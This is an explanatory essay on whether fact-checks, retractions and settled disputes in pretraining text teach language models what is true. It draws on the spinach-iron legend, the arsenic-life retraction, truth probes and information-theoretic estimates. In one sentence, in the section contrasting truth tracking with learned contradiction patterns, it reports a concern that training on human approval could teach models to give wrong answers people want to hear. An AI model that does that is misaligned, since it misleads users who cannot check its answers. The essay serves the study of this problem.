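# Do corrections, retractions and settled disputes in training text teach a language model what is true?

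## How text predictors are trained, and what corrective text is

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire much of their ability by predicting text that people have written. Some of it is corrective text, in which someone says that an earlier claim was wrong or reports the outcome of a dispute. For example, journalists debunk rumours, journals retract papers, laboratories report that they could not repeat a famous result, and historians describe how a long dispute among scientists ended. To predict such passages well, a model often has to predict which way the judgement will go. It might learn to do this by representing which claims are true, or it might only learn what sort of claim people tend to contradict.

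### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, uses the example "So long and thanks for". Its hypothetical model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

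Training needs a score for how good the probabilities are. The usual one looks only at the token that actually came next and asks how much probability the model had given it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose the model has read the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability of 1/4. Its surprisal at that word is −log₂(1/4), or 2 bits. At a probability of 1/2 the surprisal would have been 1 bit, and at 1/16 it would have been 4. Prediction loss is the average of this quantity over all the tokens in a text:

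loss = (1/T) · Σ −log₂ p(token t | all earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens. (Many published figures, including those Raschka discusses, use natural logarithms; dividing by 0.693 turns them into bits.)

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) explains an old result of information theory, that a model's loss in bits is also the expected number of bits needed to store the text when the model's probabilities are used to compress it. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) measured this on English news articles from 2026, using a family of models released about a year earlier, so the articles were unlikely to be in their training text. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, and a byte is roughly one English letter. The common compression program gzip reduced this to 3.03 bits per byte. The smallest language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reduced it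 to 0.80, and one with 14 billion reduced it to 0.60.

At 0.60 bits per letter, the loss on a hundred-letter sentence is about 60 bits. If the sentence ends by declaring a claim true or false, that choice adds at most 1 bit, on average, for a model that has learned only how often each outcome occurs. Getting such judgements right can therefore reduce the total loss only slightly.

### What training strengthens

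A model's parameters are the numbers that determine how it turns a context into probabilities. Llama 3.1 405B, an example from Jurafsky and Martin, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens of text. Gradient descent sets the parameters. The model predicts a batch of text, and a calculation that runs backwards through the network then finds, for each parameter, how much the loss on that batch would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. The training program shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch.

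Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described in 1951. A player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and learns the right answer after every miss. In the machine version, the model predicts each piece from the real text up to that point, regardless of its own earlier guesses. This matters for corrections because when the model reaches the word "false" in an article, its input already includes the claim, who made it, the evidence and the tone.

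A training pressure is a push on a model's parameters towards any ability that would lower prediction loss, whether or not anyone chose that ability. In the textbook's examples, a model that can complete "The square root of 4 is" has picked up some arithmetic, and one that can name the author of *A Room of One's Own* has picked up a fact about literature. By the same mechanism, a model that has often seen "The professor said that" followed by "he" may come to associate professors with men, because learning how people write about the world lowers the loss just as learning facts about it does.

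A pressure can be weak, too, and here the arithmetic helps. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built an artificial language in which every text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. An ordinary-language equivalent would be "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". In a fraction ρ of the texts both attributes are correct. In the rest, both are random. A model that uses the first pair to work out which kind of text it is reading can predict the final token better. When the number of possible attributes is very large, the saving on that token approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

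H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is one bit when half the texts are correct, and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Small networks trained on this language first memorised the pairs. Later they developed an internal signal that separated correct texts from garbled ones, and their loss fell further.

So a pressure towards something like a truth signal can exist, and gradient descent can respond to it. Some evidence suggests that the necessary regularity also occurs in real writing. In a collection of labelled news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that about 2.1% of event mentions carried the label "certainly false", and that two mentions from one article both carried it about twice as often as chance would predict. But in their artificial world, as they acknowledge, "truth" is whichever attribute appears most often with a subject in the training data. Had the data mostly paired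 France with Rome, the same signal would have marked Rome as correct. The experiment shows how a model can learn to separate the usual from the unusual. Corrections might push it further, towards what is true even when most texts have it wrong.

Every argument from training pressure has another limit, because two models that assign the same probabilities have the same loss, however they compute those probabilities. If a simple rule of thumb predicts a passage as well as real understanding would, training on that passage creates no pressure to develop understanding.

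Memory is one such easy substitute. When news of a retraction has spread over fifty web pages, a model can predict the fiftieth by recalling the other forty-nine, but it has nothing to recall when it sees the first. Training measures the model's loss on each batch before the model learns from that batch, and Greene shows that the sum of these losses over the whole run is the length of an encoding of the entire training text. Abilities that carry over to unseen passages therefore reduce this total from the first encounter. Developers also remove many duplicate pages before training, which makes plain recall less useful, though a story retold in different words will usually survive the filter.

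### Pretraining and finetuning

Pretraining is the process described so far, run over a very large and varied collection of text. The resulting base model predicts text and has not been specifically trained to answer questions. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a series of snapshots of the web, and developers add curated material such as Wikipedia and books. Some public collections also contain large numbers of academic papers. The training text therefore includes debunkings, encyclopaedia articles and journal notices, mixed with everything else, including the claims they correct.

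Finetuning is further training of a pretrained model. In the sense used in the same textbook's chapter *Large Language Models*, developers keep running the prediction procedure on new data, such as legal or medical text. They also use several later stages to turn a base model into an assistant. They train it on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses of which people or another model preferred one, and finally on problems with checkable answers. Raschka says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and the later stages let it access that knowledge. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), similarly holds in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the field's many other techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

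Pretraining a large model again for every test costs too much, so researchers often study the effect of a certain kind of text by finetuning an existing model on a few thousand documents. That model has already learned about most subjects, and its earlier training can counteract the effect of the new documents. A result from finetuning may therefore not hold for text that is mixed with trillions of other tokens during pretraining.

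The chapter *Large Language Models* states that the training algorithms it describes have no way to enforce that what a model generates is correct. This is right as a description of the loss, since the formula contains only the probabilities of tokens. But a model might still learn what is true indirectly. Some writers looked at the world before they wrote, and what they found determined which words they used, so knowing what they found could help a model predict those words.

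### The kinds of corrective text

Corrective text is the most obvious place to look for such a route. Its most important part is the verdict, where the author says whether a claim is true or false. In the invented sentence "The claim that beetroot juice cures snoring is false," the verdict is the word "false," and the words before it set out the question it answers.

Fact-checks come closest to this pattern. A journalist takes a circulating claim, sets out the evidence and ends with a rating. Lists of common misconceptions similarly address many claims at once, but each entry in Wikipedia's list gives only the correction, and the reader has to infer the mistake. A model that predicts such an entry has to produce the correct statement, and the mistaken one doesn't appear in the text.

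Newspapers and journals also correct themselves. An erratum usually repairs an error introduced during production, and a corrigendum repairs one that the author made; both tend to concern a name, a figure or a label. A retraction is much more serious. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, defines it as a way to alert readers to articles so flawed that their findings "cannot be relied upon" (quoted by the publisher MDPI in *Amending the Scientific Record*). The retracted article normally stays in the literature with a mark on it, so a model may well train on both the article and the notice.

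A mistaken paper may contain little sign of its mistake. In 2002 the journal *Science* published a report that a common recreational dose of MDMA (ecstasy) damaged dopamine neurons in monkeys. The researchers later retracted it because the animals had received methamphetamine instead. The paper's style would not have revealed the mix-up, although a reader who knew the pharmacology well might have found the result odd.

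Other retractions have little to do with whether a particular finding is right. Paper mills, businesses that produce and sell fraudulent papers, have led publishers to withdraw articles by the hundreds or even thousands. In Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, names such systematic failures of peer review as the main reason for revising the committee's guidelines. A model could predict many of these notices from the journal and the style of the paper, without assessing the chemistry or medicine in it. Journals also publish expressions of concern, which warn readers about an article before an inquiry has reached a conclusion.

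Replication reports and histories of settled disputes are less one-sided. A team that repeats an experiment may or may not get the original result, and the title does not always reveal which. A history describes the rival positions and then reports which one won, and the winner is sometimes a claim that most experts had once dismissed. A model gains almost nothing by working out the verdict from the claim when the heading "Retraction" has already revealed it. It would gain more from being able to tell which claim was right in a replication report or a history, where the outcome can stay uncertain until late in the text.

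### Two answers to one question

Suppose a model gives "false" a probability of 0.95 at the end of the beetroot sentence, so its loss on that word is only 0.07 bits. The first possible explanation is that the model has learned enough about airways and sleep to identify the claim as untrue. If so, predicting corrections has taught it something about which claims are true, and it applies this even to claims that no author has yet judged. This is roughly what "truth tracking" means.

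The second answer is that the model has learned the contradiction pattern, meaning regularities of wording, topic and source that help predict that a claim will be denied. For example, claims that a single food is a miracle cure are usually denied, so the model could predict a denial of the claim that beetroot cures snoring without having learned anything about beetroot or snoring.

The answers are not mutually exclusive, and a model could rely on a mixture that varies by subject. An ordinary quiz will not easily distinguish them. Most claims that fact-checkers reject are false, so a model that has learned only the pattern will do well on a test made from old fact-checks. The informative cases are the exceptions, such as a folk remedy that works or a sober, well-written paper that is wrong.

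The difference matters mainly for questions that no one has already looked into, and many researchers hope to use models for those too. As models begin to work on problems that users cannot check, a user's approval becomes a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, warns that the usual methods of training on human judgements might then teach models to give answers that people want to hear, even when they are wrong. One proposed solution is to extract what a model already represents as true without giving it human-labelled examples. This assumes that the model formed such a representation during pretraining.

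Suppose an amateur makes a new claim that reads like a hoax but is correct, and a respected laboratory makes one that reads well but is mistaken. No one has tested either claim. A model that tracks truth would favour the amateur's claim, at least where it knows enough about the subject. A model that has learned which kinds of claims tend to be contradicted would favour the laboratory's, and its users would have no written verdict to check its answer against.

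## Truth, expert consensus, authors' beliefs and being contradicted

A model that predicts the word "false" after the beetroot claim may be relying on what beetroot does, what experts will conclude, what this writer thinks, or which kinds of claim writers tend to deny. In an ordinary fact-check, all four lead to the same prediction, so any test meant to tell them apart needs a definition of each.

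### Four properties of a claim

A claim is true if it describes things as they are. Whether beetroot juice cures snoring depends on what the juice does to people who snore, and the answer would be the same if nobody had written about it.

The eventual consensus is what the competent community believes once a dispute is over. It is usually true, because researchers test claims and discard the ones that fail, but a community can settle on a mistake. Many claims have no eventual consensus, because they are never disputed or the dispute never ends.

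The author's belief is what the author thinks about the claim at the time of writing. It varies between texts and can differ from what the author writes, as in satire, advertising and fiction.

Finally, a claim tends to be contradicted in print to the extent that the texts discussing it deny it. No texts have discussed a brand-new claim yet, but a reader or a model can use the contradiction pattern to estimate how much future texts will deny it.

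Researchers may rarely deny a mistaken claim in print, even after specialists have exposed the mistake. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, examined 613 articles to see how other researchers had responded to three publications that exposed scientific myths. Of these articles, 468 affirmed the myth, 105 were neutral and only 40 opposed it. Anyone who judged the myths by counting denials would have thought they were well accepted.

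The table shows how the four properties agree on easy cases and separate on hard ones.

| Case | Is the claim true? | Eventual consensus | Present author's belief | Contradicted in print? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary myth, in a fact-check | No | Rejects it | False | Often |
| An ordinary fact, in an encyclopaedia | Yes | Accepts it | True | Rarely |
| A false claim nobody ever corrected | No | Accepts it, or never forms | True | Never |
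| A true claim, in an article that wrongly debunks it | Yes | Accepts it only if someone finds the mistake | False | Often |
| A mistaken correction that later writers corrected, in an early retelling | No | Rejects it | True | Rarely at first, more often later |
| A claim beyond human ability to check | Yes or no | None, or one that rests on something other than a check | Either | Depends on which claims it resembles |

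On the first two rows, a model that had learned any one of the properties could answer for all four.

Nobody can give a current example of a false claim that no one has corrected, because pointing out that the claim is false would correct it. A close substitute is a popular estimate of how much of the globe lichens cover. *Scientific telephone* (Drotos, Larson and McMullin, 2024) traced the estimate to a 1987 publication that had not been peer reviewed, and found no evidence behind the figure. By then 76 academic articles had repeated it, and other works had cited those articles 4,125 times. The estimate may still be roughly right, but the repetitions are not evidence that it is, because authors who copied the figure from one another would have written the same sentences if it were badly wrong.

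### What it means to track the truth

The philosopher Robert Nozick made this kind of "would have" central to his account of knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Someone who glances at a stopped clock at the one moment when it happens to be right gets a true belief about the time, but only by luck. Nozick's sensitivity condition rules this out. A person's belief in a claim p is sensitive if

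not-p □→ the person does not believe p

where the box and arrow mean "if the first were the case, the second would be". Had the time been different, the person looking at the stopped clock would have believed the same thing, so the belief fails. Nozick added a condition in the other direction, that if p were true in slightly different circumstances the person would still believe it.

Nozick also held the person's method of forming the belief fixed. In his example, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, her relatives would spare her the worry by telling her he was fine, and she would believe them. She still knows that he is well, because she formed her belief by looking at him, and looking would have shown her if he were ill.

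To apply the condition to a language model, we need something to stand in for belief. This could be an internal state that takes one value when the model treats a claim as true and another when it treats the claim as false. We then have to imagine the claim's truth being different. The model differs from the grandmother here because its parameters stay fixed after training. If beetroot juice began to cure snoring tomorrow, the model would still compute exactly what it computes today. We therefore have to imagine a change that happened before training. If beetroot juice had always worked, people would have observed different things and written different texts, and training on those texts would have produced different parameters. The model's state is sensitive if it would have had a different value as a result.

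A model can meet that condition just by remembering what it read. If the training text includes a report of a trial that tested beetroot juice, a different result would have meant a different report for the model to remember. People acquire most of their knowledge from testimony in the same way. But recall doesn't help with a claim that no one has tested. Truth tracking, as opposed to good recall, requires the model's state to vary with the truth even after someone removes every text that gives the verdict. The model would then have to work from the remaining evidence, such as what physiologists have written about airways and what chemists have written about beetroot.

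Nozick's attention to method also matters here, because a model may recall verdicts where they exist and rely on the contradiction pattern where they don't. Its answers to well-known questions could then be perfectly sensitive, but we would learn little from them about the method it uses for new questions.

Mathematical claims need different treatment, because a true theorem could not have been false. Nozick dropped the sensitivity condition for such truths. With a model, researchers can instead test a family of claims, for example by asking whether each of many large numbers is prime and checking whether the model's internal state changes with the right answer. They have to do something similar for ordinary facts, since they cannot rerun history and train the model again. They compare claims that are alike in wording, topic and source but differ in truth. This test is weaker than Nozick's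 condition, because it shows that the state differs between two claims but does not show whether the state for either claim would have changed had that claim's truth been different.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

An internal state can correlate with truth without being a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out four criteria for belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They reject the argument that a model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts sequences. That argument confuses what training rewards with how the trained system gets the reward. They point out that evolution rewarded humans for reproducing, yet humans track the truth in some domains.

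Researchers look for beliefs inside a model because its behaviour is poor evidence of what it believes. Economists can infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept, but this doesn't work for a model because it cannot collect winnings. Researchers usually use a probe, a small separate program that receives part of the internal state a sentence produces in the model, but not the sentence itself, and predicts whether the model takes the sentence to be true.

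The first criterion, accuracy, requires the probe's readings to be mostly correct on questions where the researchers know the answer and the model ought to. Coherence requires a sentence and its negation to get opposite readings, and a sentence's reading to stay the same when it is reworded without changing its meaning. Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work for cities, numbers and plants. Use requires the model to draw on the state the probe reads when it writes, which researchers can test by altering that state. If they push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then advises someone going out in the rain to take a newspaper, they have some evidence that it was using the state as a belief.

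Accuracy alone has already misled researchers. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that scored well on simple factual statements, none of which contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Adding negations to a test is easy, but separating truth from other properties, such as acceptance by the scientific community, is harder because researchers can only build these tests from settled claims, where truth and those properties coincide. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the tests cannot include questions such as whether string theory is correct or whether most people benefit from multivitamins, even though these are the questions where we would most like to know what a model believes.

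We can check whether a set of beliefs is coherent without knowing which of them are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent set of beliefs will not include both. In some cases, this check can distinguish a state that represents truth from one that represents current acceptance. If physicists have accepted neither string theory nor its denial, a state that represents "accepted by physicists" will be "no" for both, while a state that represents truth should favour one or divide its confidence between them.

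It is much harder to rule out that a state represents the eventual expert consensus instead of the truth. Such a state would be accurate on settled questions and coherent wherever a consensus forms. It could be uniform across subjects, and it would help the model predict what people write. It could therefore meet all four criteria for belief and still be wrong wherever the experts will be wrong. The criteria help to establish that a model has beliefs, but showing that those beliefs track the truth requires a separate argument.

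### The spinach story and its correctors

In 1981 the cancer researcher Terence Hamblin wrote in a humorous article for the Christmas issue of the *British Medical Journal* that spinach owed its reputation for iron to nineteenth-century workers who had "put the decimal point in the wrong place". He wrote that German chemists had discovered the tenfold error in the 1930s. The story spread to the BBC, university websites and chemistry textbooks, which usually added that the mistake had led Popeye to eat spinach.

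Sutton, a criminologist, repeated it in a lecture on bad data and then wanted a reference. *Spinach, Iron and Popeye* (Sutton, 2010) recounts that he expected the search to take about thirty minutes, but two weeks of reading old nutrition journals produced nothing. Later writers cited Hamblin or nobody, and Hamblin's article had 13 references, none of them for the decimal point. Hamblin told Sutton that he could not remember his source but was sure he had not made the story up. Ole Bjørn Rekdal took up the case in *Academic Urban Legends* (2014). According to a summary in The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog on academic publishing, Rekdal found the popular correction as full of errors and unsupported statements as the tale it was meant to correct.

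Sutton's own explanation did not last either. He first concluded that Hamblin had invented the decimal error, then found the story in Arnold Bender's publications from the 1970s. In *Spinach in Blunderland*, Mielewczik and Moll (2016) examined German and French sources that Sutton had not covered and found the tenfold discrepancy in even earlier publications. A 1934 German pharmacology textbook printed a table in which some authors' iron values were more than ten times those of others. A 1960 article blamed textbooks that had presented figures for dried spinach as figures for fresh spinach.

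The old numbers support that explanation. *Dietetic Notes* (1908), a short guide to iron in foods for anaemic patients, lists spinach at 40 milligrams per 100 grams and warns that its figures are for dried substances. Fresh spinach is about nine-tenths water, so it would contain roughly 4 milligrams per 100 grams. Sutton quotes a modern American figure of 6.43 milligrams in 180 grams of boiled spinach, which is about 3.6 milligrams per 100 grams. So the old measurement was about right, but a reader who missed the warning would have overestimated the iron in fresh spinach tenfold.

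The decimal-point story remains unfounded as Hamblin told it, but it may yet have some basis. Mielewczik and Moll mention decimal errors in some textbooks that reprinted the early values, though they do not trace the legend to those errors. A blog post, *The wrong old narrative*, describes a real decimal error in a 1939 article in *Science*, but that article was about dried peas and beans, and the idea that Bender misremembered it as being about spinach is a guess.

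Before 2010, three of the four properties would have misled a model about the decimal-point claim. Writers who repeated the claim believed it, hardly anyone contradicted it, and it looked like the settled view. It was also presented as a correction, so a model that had learned to treat corrections as true would have rated it true. Relying on the most recent correction would have worked better, although in 2010 a model doing so would have rated it true that Hamblin had made the story up.

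Whether the older claim, that spinach is rich in iron, is true depends on what "rich" means. Sutton notes that a serving of boiled spinach contains more iron than a hamburger patty, but that the body can use only a fraction of it. A science writer at McGill University, who had failed to check the facts in an earlier article on spinach, now answers "Yes and no" to the question of whether it is a good source of iron. Debunkers who wrote that spinach has hardly more iron than other vegetables were therefore wrong about its iron content, though their conclusion about diet was reasonable. A model that stored one verdict for "the spinach myth" would be wrong about either the iron content or the dietary value.

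### The arsenic-life retraction

In December 2010 *Science* published a paper by Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues reporting that a bacterium from Mono Lake in California could use arsenic in place of phosphorus, an element found in all known life. Critics soon suspected that phosphate had contaminated the materials. *Science* printed eight technical comments in 2011 and, in 2012, two failed attempts to reproduce the finding. According to Scientific American's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy*, those two studies suggested that the microbe was very good at sequestering arsenic but did not depend on it to live or reproduce.

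The journal retracted the paper in July 2025. Editor-in-chief Holden Thorp explains why it had not done so in 2012 in the retraction notice, which Why Evolution Is True's *Science finally retracts the 2010 arsenic life paper* (2025) reproduces at length. At that time, the journal retracted papers only for data manipulation or for problems that authors themselves reported. It had since expanded its standards to cover any paper whose experiments "do not support its key conclusions", even without fraud.

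The case against the paper rested on critiques that had been public for at least thirteen years, and the main change since then was in the journal's rule for retracting papers. The retraction would therefore have given a model that tracked the truth about the bacterium almost no reason to revise its view, but it would have completely changed the answer of a model that tracked which papers are marked as retracted.

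The wording of the rule also matters, because experiments can fail to support a conclusion that is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chemist gave the arsenic claim a probability of 1% before reading the paper, and thought the reported results 25 times more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. The odds rise from 1:99 to 25:99, or about 20%. If the chemist then learns that contamination would have produced the same results either way, the probability goes back to 1%, not to zero. A failed replication, by contrast, is evidence against the claim itself. If failure is ten times more likely when the claim is false, the odds fall from 1:99 to 1:990, or about 0.1%. The retracted MDMA study resembles the contamination case. Once the researchers knew that the monkeys had received methamphetamine, they had lost their evidence that ecstasy was harmful at that dose, but had gained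 none that it was safe.

There are good reasons to think the arsenic claim is false, including the failed replications and the instability of the chemical bonds it would require. But the retraction notice doesn't identify a specific error. Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) reports that the editors raised contamination only in an accompanying blog post because, according to Thorp, a notice would not usually go into such detail. Most of the authors signed a letter objecting to the retraction and standing by their data. One of them, Ariel Anbar, maintained that they had answered the contamination argument in 2011, and that journals would have to withdraw half the literature if disputes over interpretation were enough to justify retraction.

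Not everyone who rejected the finding wanted the paper withdrawn. Some researchers welcomed the retraction, while others questioned whether it was the best way to correct the record, according to The Scientist's *Retraction of Controversial Arsenic-Life Paper Stirs Debate Among Scientists*. One reader who commented on Retraction Watch's report thought from the start that the results were almost certainly wrong, but opposed the retraction because journals should keep retractions mainly for fraud and incompetence. Bruce Alberts, who was editor-in-chief when the critiques appeared, supported it and wanted journals to retract clearly incorrect papers much more often. A model could learn everything about this disagreement over what retractions are for without learning any microbiology.

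Retellings can also overstate a verdict. The introduction to Horizons' *Dispute about retracting an article* (2026) says the paper was retracted because its conclusions "have been proven to be incorrect". Thorp's notice says only that the conclusions are unsupported. Far more people write about a retraction than write the notice, so a model's training text may contain the stronger version more often, whether or not retractions affect the model's beliefs.

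The absence of a retraction is even harder to interpret. Retraction Watch reports that this retraction had been in preparation since at least October 2024, after a *New York Times* reporter contacted *Science* for a story about Wolfe-Simon. Thorp said the journal had no plans to review its other papers that had drawn published technical criticism. A paper with comparable faults that no reporter asked about could therefore remain in the journal unmarked, and it would look the same as a sound paper in a model's training text.

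## The argument that corrections reward knowing what is true

Some corrections are mistaken, as in the spinach story, and others reflect a journal's rules more than the world, as with arsenic life. They could still teach a model something about truth if verdicts follow the facts often enough. The argument that they do has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Verdicts depend on evidence. Someone who writes that a claim is false has usually looked at trials, documents or measurements, or has relied on somebody who did.
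2. Evidence depends on the facts. If beetroot juice cured snoring, a trial of it would probably have come out differently.
3. The model has read much of this evidence, or evidence related to it, in other texts.
4. So a model that infers from the evidence whether a claim is true can predict the verdict better, and training pushes it towards doing so.

Suppose a model has to predict the word after "Does beetroot juice cure snoring? The answer is", and its training text contained no verdict on the claim. The training text did include medical explanations of how people snore when soft tissue vibrates in a narrowed airway. It also included the fact that beetroot contains nitrate, which the body can turn into a substance that widens blood vessels. Widening blood vessels has no obvious effect on the airway, so a model that combined these facts would give "no" a higher probability than a model that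 could only guess. If the next word is "no", the first model has a lower loss.

### Why a text predictor might track truth at all

Some critics reject the conclusion whatever the premises, because they think a system that only predicts words has no use for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reply to two of them in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together by how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning". Shanahan argued that the internal mechanisms of a sequence predictor cannot be sensitive to whether the sequences are true. Levinstein and Herrmann answer, as they do again in their later paper on belief, that the training objective does not determine how a model meets it, and that telling true from false could be a good way to predict text.

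They compare the model to an investor who cares only about her returns but still needs beliefs about companies to choose her investments. Similarly, the ideal agent in decision theory values only utility but needs good probabilities to choose well. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which it calculates from the probability of each possible outcome and how much it values that outcome. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the objection from next-word training, along with a related objection that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what language models do.

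The investor example shows that tracking the truth can serve another goal, but not that it always will. Levinstein and Herrmann cite work in evolutionary theory on cases where the pressure towards accurate belief disappears. In some strategic interactions, individuals do better if they misperceive the payoffs. Other models describe when an organism should learn about its surroundings before acting and when it should act without learning about them. They therefore conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

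A fact-checking column can resemble either situation. If 95% of its verdicts are "false", a model that always gives "false" a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of only 0.29 bits on the verdict, so medical knowledge could reduce the loss by at most that much. If the verdicts divide evenly, knowledge could reduce the loss by up to 1 bit. To find out how much of the reduction requires knowing the truth, we have to subtract what a model could achieve without knowing it.

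### What truth is worth on one verdict

Let T be whether the claim is true, V the verdict, and K the surface cues that the model can see before the verdict, such as the wording of the claim and who made it. The saving that truth offers beyond the cues is the conditional mutual information

I(T; V | K) = H(V | K) − H(V | T, K)

where H(V | K) is the average uncertainty about the verdict, in bits, for a predictor that makes the best use of the cues. H(V | T, K) is the uncertainty that remains for a predictor that also knows whether the claim is true. The difference is the most that knowing the truth can take off the loss at the verdict.

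In an invented example, 30% of the claims that a group of correctors examine are false. The correctors debunk a false claim with probability 0.9 and a true one, by mistake, with probability 0.1, so the overall chance of a debunking is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. If a model uses only this figure to predict whether a claim will be debunked, its uncertainty is 0.925 bits. If it can also use whether the claim is true, the chance is either 0.9 or 0.1, and the uncertainty is 0.469 bits in both cases.

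A surface cue, such as the phrase "doctors don't want you to know", might appear in 80% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones, while the correctors ignore it and respond only to whether a claim is true. The cue would then appear in 38% of all claims, and 63% of the claims containing it would be false. The chance of a debunking therefore rises to 0.605 when the cue is present and falls to 0.177 when it is absent. Given the cue alone, the uncertainty about whether a debunking follows averages 0.786 bits. Also knowing whether the claim is true lowers this to 0.469 bits, so truth adds 0.317 bits beyond the cue.

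A model, however, has to estimate the truth from what it has read, and it will sometimes be wrong. The table includes two models with imperfect judgement, whose mistakes are unrelated to the cue and to the correctors' mistakes.

| What the model uses | Uncertainty about the verdict (bits) | Saving beyond the cue (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Only how often claims are debunked | 0.925 | – |
| The cue | 0.786 | 0 |
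| The cue and a judgement that is right 80% of the time | 0.700 | 0.086 |
| The cue and a judgement that is right 95% of the time | 0.560 | 0.226 |
| The cue and the truth | 0.469 | 0.317 |

A model that judges four claims out of five correctly gets only about a quarter of the available saving. Early in training, when its judgement is poor, the model gains very little from using it. The gain grows faster as the judgement improves, but something has to improve it that far first.

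The figure of 0.317 also depends on the cue being only moderately reliable. If the phrase appeared in 95% of false claims and 5% of true ones, knowing the truth would add only 0.109 bits. A real model has many cues, including the topic, the publication and who made the claim. It may also have memorized a verdict on the same claim from another page, in which case knowing the truth adds almost nothing.

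The saving vanishes if the correctors go by the cue. Suppose they debunk 90% of the claims that contain the phrase and 10% of the rest, without looking at any evidence. They would still debunk 74% of the false claims and 26% of the true ones, because false claims contain the phrase more often. Their verdicts would clearly correlate with the facts, but a model that already used the phrase to predict verdicts would predict them no better by knowing which claims were true, so I(T; V | K) would be zero. Even if most debunked claims are false, then, the argument fails unless the verdicts also follow the truth among claims that look alike.

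### From one verdict to a whole training run

Verdicts are a small part of what a model reads. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that one token in 100,000 is a verdict like those in the example. Averaged over all tokens, the saving from knowing the truth is then

0.317 / 100,000 ≈ 0.0000032 bits per token

Greene's larger model had a loss of 0.60 bits per letter, or about 2.4 bits per token if a token is four letters long. Knowing the truth about every disputed claim would therefore lower the total loss by roughly one part in 760,000. In Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial language, a truth signal could lower the loss by up to one bit on one token in four, which is about 80,000 times as large a reduction per token.

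A small average saving per verdict can still add up over a long training run. Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which at this rate would contain 150 million verdicts, for a total saving of about 48 million bits. Models learn facts that save far fewer bits. If 10,000 passages mention the author of *A Room of One's Own*, and knowing her name saves 10 bits each time, the total is 100,000 bits. But a name is a single association that the model can reuse unchanged, while the 48 million bits are spread over claims about diets, vaccines, bridges and elections, and to save them the model has to judge each claim on its own evidence.

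Learning to do this may be easier than it looks, because other text already rewards most of the knowledge involved. *Quick thoughts on language models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses gravity as an example. The web contains many descriptions of objects falling when people let go of them, others of what happens to dropped objects on the Moon or on a space station, and explanations of Newton's mechanics and general relativity. A model that learns how gravity works can predict all of these better. It would then have the physics it needs to judge a hoax about a floating boulder, even if it had never read a fact-check. Corrective text would only have to reward it for connecting this knowledge to the word "false".

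I think the most plausible form of the argument is that corrections could teach a model to use what it already knows to judge whether a claim stands. Corrections alone create too weak a pressure to teach it physiology or physics. Like fact-checks, stories in which a character is wrong, exam answers with a marker's comments and online arguments between strangers also reward this use of knowledge.

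The word that announces the verdict is not the only one that truth helps to predict, either. A fact-check often describes the evidence before it gives a rating. If a model expects the beetroot claim to be false, it will also expect the trial to have "found no difference", and it makes its saving on those words. By the time it reaches the rating, it can infer the outcome from the article itself, and its own knowledge of beetroot has little left to add. The chain rule of information theory describes this division:

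I(T; E, V | K) = I(T; E | K) + I(T; V | E, K)

where E is the article's account of the evidence. The left-hand side is what truth saves over the whole article, and the two terms on the right show how much of it falls on the evidence and how much on the verdict.

In the example, the cue leaves 0.645 bits of uncertainty about whether the claim is true. The true-or-false label alone therefore cannot reduce a model's total loss on the article by more than 0.645 bits, however long the article is. Information about why the claim is false can reduce the loss further because it also helps predict the explanation, but that is much more information than a single label.

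### Where the premises hold

Verdicts are most closely tied to evidence when the people giving them have checked the claim themselves. A team that repeats an experiment reports what happened, and a good fact-checker telephones the people involved. A copied verdict still reflects the evidence if the original writer examined it. But none of the people repeating the spinach correction had seen evidence for the misplaced decimal point. Writers can also cite a source as support for the opposite of what it shows. In Letrud and Hernes's study, most of the articles that cited a debunking affirmed the myth.

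Evidence no longer depends on the facts it is meant to establish when something else produces it, as methamphetamine did in the ecstasy study. The retraction meant that the experiment was unsound, but it didn't settle whether the claim about ecstasy was true. So before asking whether a retraction rewards knowing the truth, we have to say which claim we mean.

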